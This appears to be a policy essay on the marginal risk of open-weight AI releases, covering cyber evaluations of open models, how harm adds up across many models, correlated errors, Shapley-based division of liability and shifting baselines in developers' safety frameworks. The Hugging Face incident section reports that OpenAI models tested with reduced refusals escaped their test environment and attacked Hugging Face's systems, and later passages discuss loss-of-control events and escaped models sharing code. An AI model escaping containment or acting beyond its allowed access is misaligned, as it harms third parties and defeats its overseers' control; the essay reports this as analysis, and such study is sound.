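The cyber results were out of date within a year. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of two newer open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and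 then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI's network had no active defenders, and its results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because OpenAI used different networks, but an open model could now get a third of the way through a long attack by itself.

GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run than the Claude models. AISI put the cost of a long run on a simulated network at about $85 for either Claude model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6.

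More capable open models soon followed. The two governments' institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Aspen Digital's summary, it performed better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. The marginal risk can't be determined from this finding without a comparison with closed models or skilled people. The finding suggests that shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it would help defend against such attacks.

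Evaluators often report how many months open models lag behind closed ones. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and the later GLM-5.3. These figures show that restricting a closed model gives only a matter of months before an open one has similar skills. They are not enough to establish that the gap is steadily closing, especially as two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026.

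*Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes that reviewers of a release should ask whom withholding it would delay, and by how much. The paper distinguishes the delay between release dates, which is not itself a measure of risk, from the time a particular person needs to find a substitute and the time until an actual attack or defence. If a developer held back its weights for six months, a state-backed team with its own models might lose no time, while a small criminal group or a hospital's security staff might lose the full six months.

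### The case for the method

Judging a release by the difference it makes focuses the assessment on what the decision can change. A regulator that blamed each new model for all the fraud in the country would have to refuse a modest translation model because fraud was high, even though the refusal would protect nobody.

The method also requires people to hold open and closed models to the same standard. NTIA valued it as a safeguard against stricter rules for open weights than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Kapoor and colleagues likewise caution against assuming that a closed release is safe, because users often get around its safeguards. An assessor who compares the two has to examine how well those safeguards work.

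Looking at the whole path to a harm can reveal better places to stop it. No one can control the spread of image models that run on a home computer, but a hosting site can remove variants made to depict particular women, and social media companies can take down the pictures. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, makes the same point about banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless evidence makes them confident of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce.

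The commentary found little evidence in August 2025 that open models were materially increasing the risk of catastrophe. The 2026 models have weakened that factual claim, at least for cyberattacks. The commentary's argument about the burden of proof still stands, but conflicts with NTIA's observation that proof may come only after release. Supporters of openness would accept some risk of acting too late, because restrictions have drawbacks from the first day. People who fear a single catastrophe more than those drawbacks will want the burden of proof to fall on the developer.

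Restricting open releases would hinder some research. Scientists who have a model's weights can study its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may retire it. Some studies need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people talk. AISI, which warns about open models' hacking capabilities, uses open weights for some of its safety research. However, to learn whether a model's biases came from its training data, a researcher needs the data as well as the weights.

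Open weights also help smaller firms compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, which a start-up can avoid spending by adapting the finished models. They expected this to increase competition among companies that build AI products, but not among the few that supply chips and computing. They also hoped that easy customization would make products more varied and so less likely to fail together. The scans of open servers found the same few model families almost everywhere, which suggests that this hasn't happened much.

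The six steps assess only risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against harms, leaves out what is lost by withholding a model, and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer could therefore have good reason to publish a model despite considerable marginal risk, or little to gain from publishing one whose marginal risk is low.

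### An open model in defence

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. This let them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company.

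OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open models. It also disclosed that its own models, including an unreleased one, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced, and they had escaped the test environment to look for the answers. The 2024 assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools was wrong, at least for the first days of this incident, though an open model partly compensated.

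One incident can't establish how often this happens, and Hugging Face has an interest in the story because its business is hosting open models. The company says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. Another remedy would be to approve defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. But ORF Middle East, a policy institute, points out that only a few hundred organisations have such access to the most capable American models, and that the people drawing up the lists can't know who will be attacked next.

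The benefit of a release, like its risk, has to be measured against a baseline. Hugging Face needed one capable model that it could run itself, and V4-Pro was already available when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If V4-Pro could have done the job, GLM-5.2 added little to the defence, just as one more model of equal ability may add little to an attack.

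## How does total harm grow with each added model, and how much belongs to each?

How much harm one more model adds depends on how the harm occurs. The new model may expose more people to a fault, or it may only give the same people another way to do what they could already do. It may also combine with older models, or fail at the same time as they do. The total grows differently in each case, and an assessor who uses the wrong formula can be off by a factor of hundreds.

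### Harm that rises with users

Accidents such as bad medical advice follow the simplest pattern. If *u*ᵢ people use model *i*, and each has a chance *r*ᵢ of coming to harm, the expected number of victims is

*H* = *u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*r*ₙ

In an invented example, a model with a million users harms one in 10,000 of them, or 100 people. A second model has the same fault and half a million users. If those users are all new to AI advice, the second model adds 50 victims. If they all came over from the first model, it adds none. If they used to rely on a safer product that harmed one in 100,000, it adds 45. An assessor therefore has to find out where a new model's users come from, which comparing the models' abilities can't reveal.

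The formula treats each person's risk as constant. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that some harms may build up with repeated use. For example, an assistant might keep agreeing with a user who distrusts everyone, even though each answer is acceptable by itself. The risk would then rise with the time people spend using the assistant, and a count of users would understate the total harm. They draw on research into social media and present the argument as something to investigate in AI.

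### Access that saturates

Deliberate misuse adds up differently, because someone who already has an adequate model may have no use for another. Suppose 100 people want to commit a certain fraud, and each new model reaches 60% of them, independently of the other models. After *n* models, the number who can use at least one is

100 × (1 − 0.4^*n*)

The first model reaches 60 people, the second adds 24 and the third adds about 10. The tenth adds almost nobody.

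The groups of people that different models reach are probably not independent, since people who find one model easy to use will tend to find the next one easy too. If models A and B reach 60 people each, but 50 of them are the same people, together the models reach 60 + 60 − 50 = 70, so whichever comes second adds only 10. The more the groups overlap, the sooner the total levels off as models are added.

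This levelling off applies to the number of people with access. Harm can keep growing if those people misuse models more, perhaps because a new one is cheaper to run.

### When a second model adds nothing

Model B adds nothing to misuse if everyone it could help can already do just as much harm with A. This requires the models to be equally capable, along with the three conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt: people know about A, can easily switch between models, and gain nothing from combining them. Williams and colleagues were writing about companies that relax their safeguards after a rival has done so, but the conditions apply equally well to publishing weights.

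Awareness fails if some would-be misusers don't know what A can do, perhaps because information about its dangerous abilities isn't public. Some of the ten people whom only B reaches may never have heard of A.

Switching costs depend on a model's computing needs and on how hard it is to build into other software. Williams and colleagues think these costs are usually low, though moving from a closed model to an open one can be expensive. Switching costs can also differ a good deal among derivatives of one base model. For someone without a server, a compressed copy may be the first version they can use. Switching costs are much lower between two finetunes of the same size and format.

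Complementarity means that two models do more harm together than the sum of what each does alone. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) gives a pollution example in which damage equals the square of total emissions. One firm's 15 units would do 225 of damage alone, and another's 25 units would do 625. Together the firms emit 40 units and do 1,600 of damage, which is 750 more than the sum of those two amounts. People may likewise be able to do more harm with several AI models than with any one. This is less likely with near-identical models, which have few different strengths to combine.

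Total harm can also jump at a threshold, even if nobody combines the models. For example, if a fraud office can investigate 1,000 cases a month and already receives 900, it could cope with 80 more from one model, but 160 more from two would overwhelm it.

The three conditions cover only misuse, so even if they all hold, accidents can still rise with the number of users. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, needs separate treatment because it doesn't require a misuser, who might have chosen another model instead.

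### Independent and shared failures

Suppose each of *n* deployments has a chance *p* of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *n* = 1,000 deployments each fail independently with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If they all share a single flaw that causes failure with the same probability, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but then all 1,000 fail together. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

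Most real collections of deployments lie in between. In the middle row of this table, about half the risk comes from a flaw that all the deployments share, and the rest comes from flaws specific to each one.

| Source of failure | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that all 1,000 fail together | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 63% | practically zero | 1 |
| Half shared, half separate | 39% | 0.05% | 1 |
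| One shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

Which row is worst depends on the harm. If every failure does the same amount of harm to one clinic, the expected harm is the same in all three rows. If patients can go to another clinic when one system fails, but have nowhere to go when they all fail, the shared flaw is worst. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, separate flaws are by far the most dangerous, because each is another chance for it to happen. Variety among models, usually seen as protection, increases the risk in this last case.

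Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two could double it. For two independent models, the chance is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If both would fail for the same reason and under the same circumstances, it stays at 1%. Copies of one model are not fully independent, but their owners give them different tools and instructions, so one copy may fail where another would not. The risk could also more than double if escaped models exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, a possibility Williams and colleagues raise.

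Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That judgement is about openness, while the arithmetic of adding up harm across many models applies to both open and closed ones.

The formula is also weaker for security flaws, because attackers choose where to look. A flaw in a base model with 1,000 deployments is worth more to them than one in a model with a single deployment, so they will probably search harder for it. If so, *p* rises with *n*, and the probability of a shared flaw is higher than in the table.

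### How often models make the same mistakes

Statisticians describe the middle ground with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. A group of *N* answers then carries as much information as this many independent ones:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured *ρ* for 15 open-weight models by collecting 2.51 million answers to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. For answers from the same model, *ρ* was 0.906, so 30 answers were worth 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, *ρ* was 0.591, so 30 answers were worth 1.65. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with 74% to 79% if the errors had been free to cancel out. After debate, the models' answers agreed much more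 closely but were hardly more accurate.

These correlations arise because the models miss the same questions in the same direction. The cause could be similar training text, something about the questions, or mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič found too few likely mistakes in the key to explain most of the correlation. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than unrelated ones.

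A larger comparison did find that related models more often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer and sharing a base architecture each raised agreement by about seven percentage points.

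When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. But the figure was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, and the researchers knew of no public link between those two. A register of declared base models would therefore miss some pairs that behave almost identically. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

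However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify the less similar pairs in advance. They compressed the writings of 38 models in pairs, because two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other tests, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the texts didn't help, as pairs at the two extremes scored 0.141 and 0.139.

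Narrower tasks give similar results:

- In Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between newer Claude and Gemini models, but only for guesses at 34 numbers in statistical models.
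- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less often than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 knew the answer to 98.4%.
- *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' judgements were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

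These figures are most relevant to accidents. If a clinic's assistant gives dangerous advice, a second assistant from another company is a weaker check than it appears. The figures are a poor guide to security, since two models may share a false belief about a drug and still respond differently to a malicious email. An assessor would need to measure separately how correlated the models' vulnerabilities are, by trying the same attacks on many models.

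### Monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this can leave society worse off even if the shared algorithm is better than any alternative each firm has. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss to errors that coincide across all the firms.

Hiring is the standard example. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

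Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about this kind of exclusion. They argue that an interview is of little use without a job, and if there are two jobs for three candidates, one candidate ends up jobless whether the firms use one algorithm or two. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect. They accept that relying on one algorithm loses information, because several different algorithms of equal quality would together capture more about the candidates. A firm could combine them into one system, but it is unclear whether this is practical.

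Their reply works because the number of jobs is fixed, but there is no such limit on how many patients medical assistants can misadvise. If every clinic's assistant overlooks the same symptom, more patients go untreated than if each assistant overlooked a different symptom and patients sought second opinions. Monoculture is therefore more worrying for accidents than for decisions that ration a fixed number of places.

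Convergence can also stay harmless for a long time, because shared tools do little damage until one of them has a flaw that nobody has noticed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers using AI help converged on the same default tools but still solved problems in varied ways.

### Dividing the harm

Each developer's share of the total depends on how the overlap is assigned. In the earlier example, A and B reach 60 misusers each and 70 together, so 50 people could use either model, and whichever model comes second adds only 10. If each developer answers only for the 10 its model adds to the other, the shares sum to 20, and nobody answers for the 50 in the overlap. If each developer answers for everyone its model reaches, the shares sum to 120.

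The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both errors by averaging the harm each model adds over every order in which the models could have been released.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| B, then A | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 35 | 70 |

If *v*(*S*) is the harm from a set of models *S*, the share of model *i* is the average of *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) over all orders in which the models could be added, where *S* is the set added before *i*. The shares always sum to the total harm. Ten perfect substitutes that reach the same 60 people each get a share of six, whereas the last-in method gives each of them zero.

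The last-in method errs in the opposite direction when causes reinforce each other, because its shares add up to more than the total harm. For the two polluters whose damage came to 1,600, the last-in shares are 975 and 1,375, which sum to 2,350. The Shapley shares are 600 and 1,000, which sum to 1,600.

The method of dividing harm affects how much care people take. In another of Lando and Schweizer's examples, two firms would each kill 70 fish by polluting alone and 100 by polluting together. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and each firm could prevent its pollution for 49. If both pollute and each pays only for the harm it adds, each owes 30, so neither has a reason to spend 49 on prevention. It is also stable for both firms to prevent pollution, since a firm that polluted alone would owe 70, but nothing guarantees that they will reach that outcome. Under the Shapley value, each would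 owe 50 if both polluted, so prevention would be cheaper.

The fish example is a serious objection to charging each developer only for the harm its model adds, because near-identical models have the same structure. However, the result assumes that the firms act at the same time. Developers usually release models one after another, and Lando and Schweizer note that Shapley shares may not give the right incentives in that case.

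The Shapley value also depends on who or what counts as a separate contributor. If two developers each publish one model, and the models are perfect substitutes that reach the same 60 people, each developer has a share of 30. If one of them then uploads two more copies under new names, the four models get 15 each and that developer's share rises to 45, although the harm hasn't changed. An assessor can prevent this by treating one developer's near-identical models as a single contributor.

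Harm is harder to divide between a base model and its derivatives, because the derivatives can't exist without the base. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes a salmon pond in which 75 units of a chemical are lethal. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each, so the fish die only if the first firm and at least one of the others pollute. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the damage to the first firm and a sixth to each of the others. The same division applies to a harm that requires a base model and either of two interchangeable finetunes. With *k* interchangeable finetunes, the base developer's share is *k*/(*k* + 1). When there are ten, that is about 91%, and each finetune's share is under 1%.

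That outcome may seem unfair if the base developer took every precaution and the finetunes' makers removed them. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses a weighted version of the Shapley value that corresponds to two steps in American law. A court first divides the harm by causation and then adjusts the shares for responsibility.

The calculation needs an estimate of the harm from every combination of models, whatever weights it uses. Ten models have 1,023 combinations, and only the harm from all ten together actually occurs. The harm from each of the other 1,022 is an estimate of what would have happened with fewer models, so calculating exact shares is realistic only for a handful of developers or a few groups of similar models.

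### Overdetermined harm in court

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful injury, a court normally asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test is the legal equivalent of the last-in method, and it fails when more than one cause was sufficient to produce the harm. In a standard example that Ferey and Dehez discuss, two careless campers each start a fire large enough to destroy a lodge, and the fires merge. Either camper can truthfully say that the lodge would have burned anyway.

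Williams and colleagues apply the point to AI companies using the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer, so no single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. A developer who defends a release by pointing to equally dangerous rivals is making the same argument as a mining company that says its precautions would not have saved the worker.

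One way to reach that verdict is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Any two mines are enough to cause the illness, but neither is enough alone, so each mine counts as a cause. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, applies similar reasoning to people who received more of a toxic substance than was needed to make them ill.

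Causing harm isn't enough to make someone liable. The campers and the mine owners were careless, but a developer may have tested a model thoroughly and had good reason to publish it. The criminal who misuses the model also bears blame. A Shapley share of 35 misusers measures a model's part in the total, but a court would still have to decide whether its developer did anything wrong.

A finding of causation does not settle how much each defendant pays. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes an Australian case in which a judge refused to divide liability equally among employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos for different periods and at different intensities. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) proposes using Shapley values to divide damages among firms that jointly overcharged their customers.

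The victim also has to collect the money. Under joint and several liability, someone whose $100 bottle was broken by two stones at once can recover the full $100 from either thrower, as *Responsibility and blame* explains. Some rules restrict this to defendants who bear most of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives an example with an AI deployer, an AI user who has no money, and damages of $100,000. A deployer with 51% of the fault can owe the full $100,000, but one with 50% owes only $50,000. If fault were spread evenly over ten near-identical models, no developer would come close to 51%, and the victim would lose the share of every developer who couldn't pay or couldn't be found.

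Market-share liability addresses a different problem, which is not knowing whose product did the damage. The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) was a woman whose mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Daughters of women who took DES had developed cancer years later, and many could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The California Supreme Court allowed claims against the makers of a substantial share of the drug, with each liable in proportion to its share of the market.

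A fraud victim whose only evidence is an email that any of ten near-identical models could have written is in a similar position. Dividing the loss by market share would require a reliable measure of each model's use, and download counts don't provide one. The makers of DES also all used the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable guide to its share of the injuries, but two derivatives with equal numbers of users may differ greatly in how often they refuse to help a fraudster.

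## Can every release pass its test while the total risk becomes unacceptable?

This can happen if each test measures only the risk added by the latest release. A limit on the risk each release may add does not limit the number of releases, so the total can keep rising even if every developer complies. How far it rises depends on the baseline assessors use and on what developers allow themselves to do after a rival releases a more dangerous model.

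### Fixed and moving baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines that developers use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, so it stays fixed as new models are released. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies didn't consistently specify which baseline they meant.

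In an invented example, a regulator allows each release to raise the risk of some harm by up to 10%, and every developer uses the full allowance. The risk before the first release is set at 100.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the latest level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2nd | 110 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 8th | 195 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
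| 20th | 612 | 673 | 10% | 573% |

With a moving baseline, all twenty releases pass. The total risk more than doubles by the eighth release and reaches about 6.7 times its original level by the twentieth. If the regulator instead compares the total with the original 100, the first release uses up the whole allowance and the second fails.

This shows how much added risk a moving baseline permits, but near-identical models may add far less. If each adds 1%, twenty of them raise the total by 22%. Better spam filters or faster vaccine production could also lower the risk between releases. Alaga and Chen likewise say only that post-AI baselines can lead to a build-up of risk.

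A moving baseline also makes the test easier to pass in small steps. A model that raised the risk by 21% in one release would fail the 10% test. If its developer first published a version that raised the risk by 10%, and then measured the full model against that version, both would pass and the public would face the same final risk. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since developers often publish intermediate versions for ordinary commercial reasons.

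A fixed baseline can also miss a build-up if assessors compare each model with the original world and ignore the other models released since. In the earlier fraud example, 1,000 households a year lost money before AI, and each of ten models added 30 more households. Suppose the rule allows a 5% increase over the original 1,000. Each model passes because it adds only 3%, but together they add 30%. This method catches models that become more dangerous, but not a growing number of equally dangerous ones. To catch both, assessors have to compare the original world with the present one, including every earlier release.

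That comparison becomes harder each year. Nobody can observe how much fraud there would be in 2026 if developers had stopped in 2023, so an assessor has to estimate it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a company holding to a fixed standard could be at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time of publication were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which could face that disadvantage.

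A strict fixed limit is also harsh on later developers. In the example with the 10% rule, the first developer uses the entire allowance, so the regulator would have to refuse a second model that added only a tenth of a percent. Someone would need to decide how developers should share the allowance. A moving baseline avoids that decision by giving every developer a new allowance.

### What companies allow themselves

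Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six of the frameworks, those of the Frontier Model Forum's members, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk measured against competitors' models.

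Four of them have since revised their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks up to September 2026, so readers can tell which clauses come from a current document and which from one the company has replaced.

| Developer | Clause on other models | Version with this clause | Latest version, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones | 2 (April 2025) | 2 |
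| Anthropic | Makes some commitments depend on its lead or on rivals' conduct | 3.0 (February 2026) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | May lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" | 1.1 (February 2025) | 2 (April 2026) |
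| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models | 1 (February 2025) | February 2026 |
| Amazon | Looks for help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | February 2025 | February 2025 |

OpenAI's conditions are the most detailed. Its clause applies when another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the two levels OpenAI treats as dangerous, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area only if it judges that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

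When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model it judged a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document on its legal obligations and confirmed that its existing framework remained the foundation of its approach.

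The requirement to remain more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but still allows it to lower its safeguards to just above that company's level. If several developers adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards in response to another's reductions.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. It could relax the required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures, on the ground that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

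In Version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic dropped its general promise, under which strict conduct was the rule and a rival's recklessness the exception. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its firmest promise to delay now depends on Anthropic being ahead. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

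Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also commits the company to following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, even when the policy doesn't require it, but this gives outsiders no assurance that it will.

The same policy shows that a company can use both kinds of baseline. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore can't make a dangerous model look harmless on this test. But Anthropic's response to the danger may still depend on its rivals.

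Meta's 2025 definition creates a problem for near-identical models. If either of two open-weight models is enough to help someone carry out an attack, each developer can point to the other's model. Read literally, the definition then makes neither model critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

In early 2025 Meta also replaced the file of that framework without changing the version number. According to Zhu, the original covered models that matched or exceeded the leading ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceeded them. A near-identical model would therefore have been outside the framework. In the 2026 version, Meta changed its response to a "high" risk from not releasing the model to deploying it with mitigations. That version requires strong evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack, which would be hard to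 provide for an open-weight model because users can retrain it.

Under another OpenAI provision, models that someone distils, finetunes or compresses from a model below the "High" level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is sensible for a single compressed copy, because testing every copy from scratch would waste effort. However, the rule doesn't require anyone to count the derivatives or add up their effects.

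Accounts differ on when Google's framework began to take competitors into account. Zhu finds a provision for weighing a model's risk against competitors' models in deployment decisions in version 3.0, but not in version 2.0. Williams and colleagues date Google's reliance on rivals to version 2.0, in which the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These findings are compatible if the version 2.0 clause concerned adopting the framework and the version 3.0 provision concerned individual releases.

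### Changes that are hard to see

Clauses in company frameworks matter only if people can tell what they are. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The frameworks still became longer, because the companies also added 173 commitments.

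When a company published an account of its revision, 64% of the material changes were not fully identifiable from it. Microsoft's list of changes in February 2026 clearly identified only 3 of 21. Language models did much of the classification, and no one other than Zhu independently checked it by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Two other models classified a sample and also labelled most of the changes as weakenings.

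These figures cover all kinds of commitments, including governance and security, and don't show that clauses on competitors caused the weakening. But they show that the baseline can change when a company revises its framework. Someone who checks a release against the current version will not notice that the company promised more a year earlier.

### Risk creep and the race to the bottom

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies using these clauses, describes the problem in much the same terms as their critics. It uses "risk creep" to mean the gradual build-up of small, individually acceptable increases in risk, and warns that an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model without considering its effects. The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open and suggests that the industry settle on a common practice.

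Williams and colleagues distinguish this slow erosion from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company abandons a safeguard and others drop theirs to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least responsible company then sets the standard for the industry. Slow erosion can happen without any company abandoning a safeguard. Each company can reasonably accept a small increase in risk, and the total may go unnoticed because nobody is responsible for monitoring it.

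A government might stop a race by dealing with the company that starts it. But in the slow version there may be no single company to deal with, so someone has to track the total risk.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can apply their clauses accurately. A company must establish that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. If it overestimates the danger of the rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, it could relax its own without justification. Even a company's own models are hard to judge. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals keep some of their safeguards confidential, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to believe that its own are better.

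Open weights remove part of this difficulty. Anyone can download a rival's open model, train away its refusals and test it for as long as they like, so the assessor doesn't have to guess what a hidden filter would have blocked. But a baseline set by an open model can't be lowered later, because the model remains available indefinitely. If a company withdraws a dangerous closed model, rivals can no longer use it to justify weaker safeguards, but they can keep citing a dangerous open one.

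Moving baselines can also make the public safer. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation, known as GAMAB from its French initials, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. When a railway introduces a safer signalling system, the next one has to match it. The AI clauses instead compare a model with the most dangerous system available, so each bad release makes the next one easier to justify. Williams and colleagues observe that it would be strange for an airline to ask permission to reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

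### Does a small addition excuse a release?

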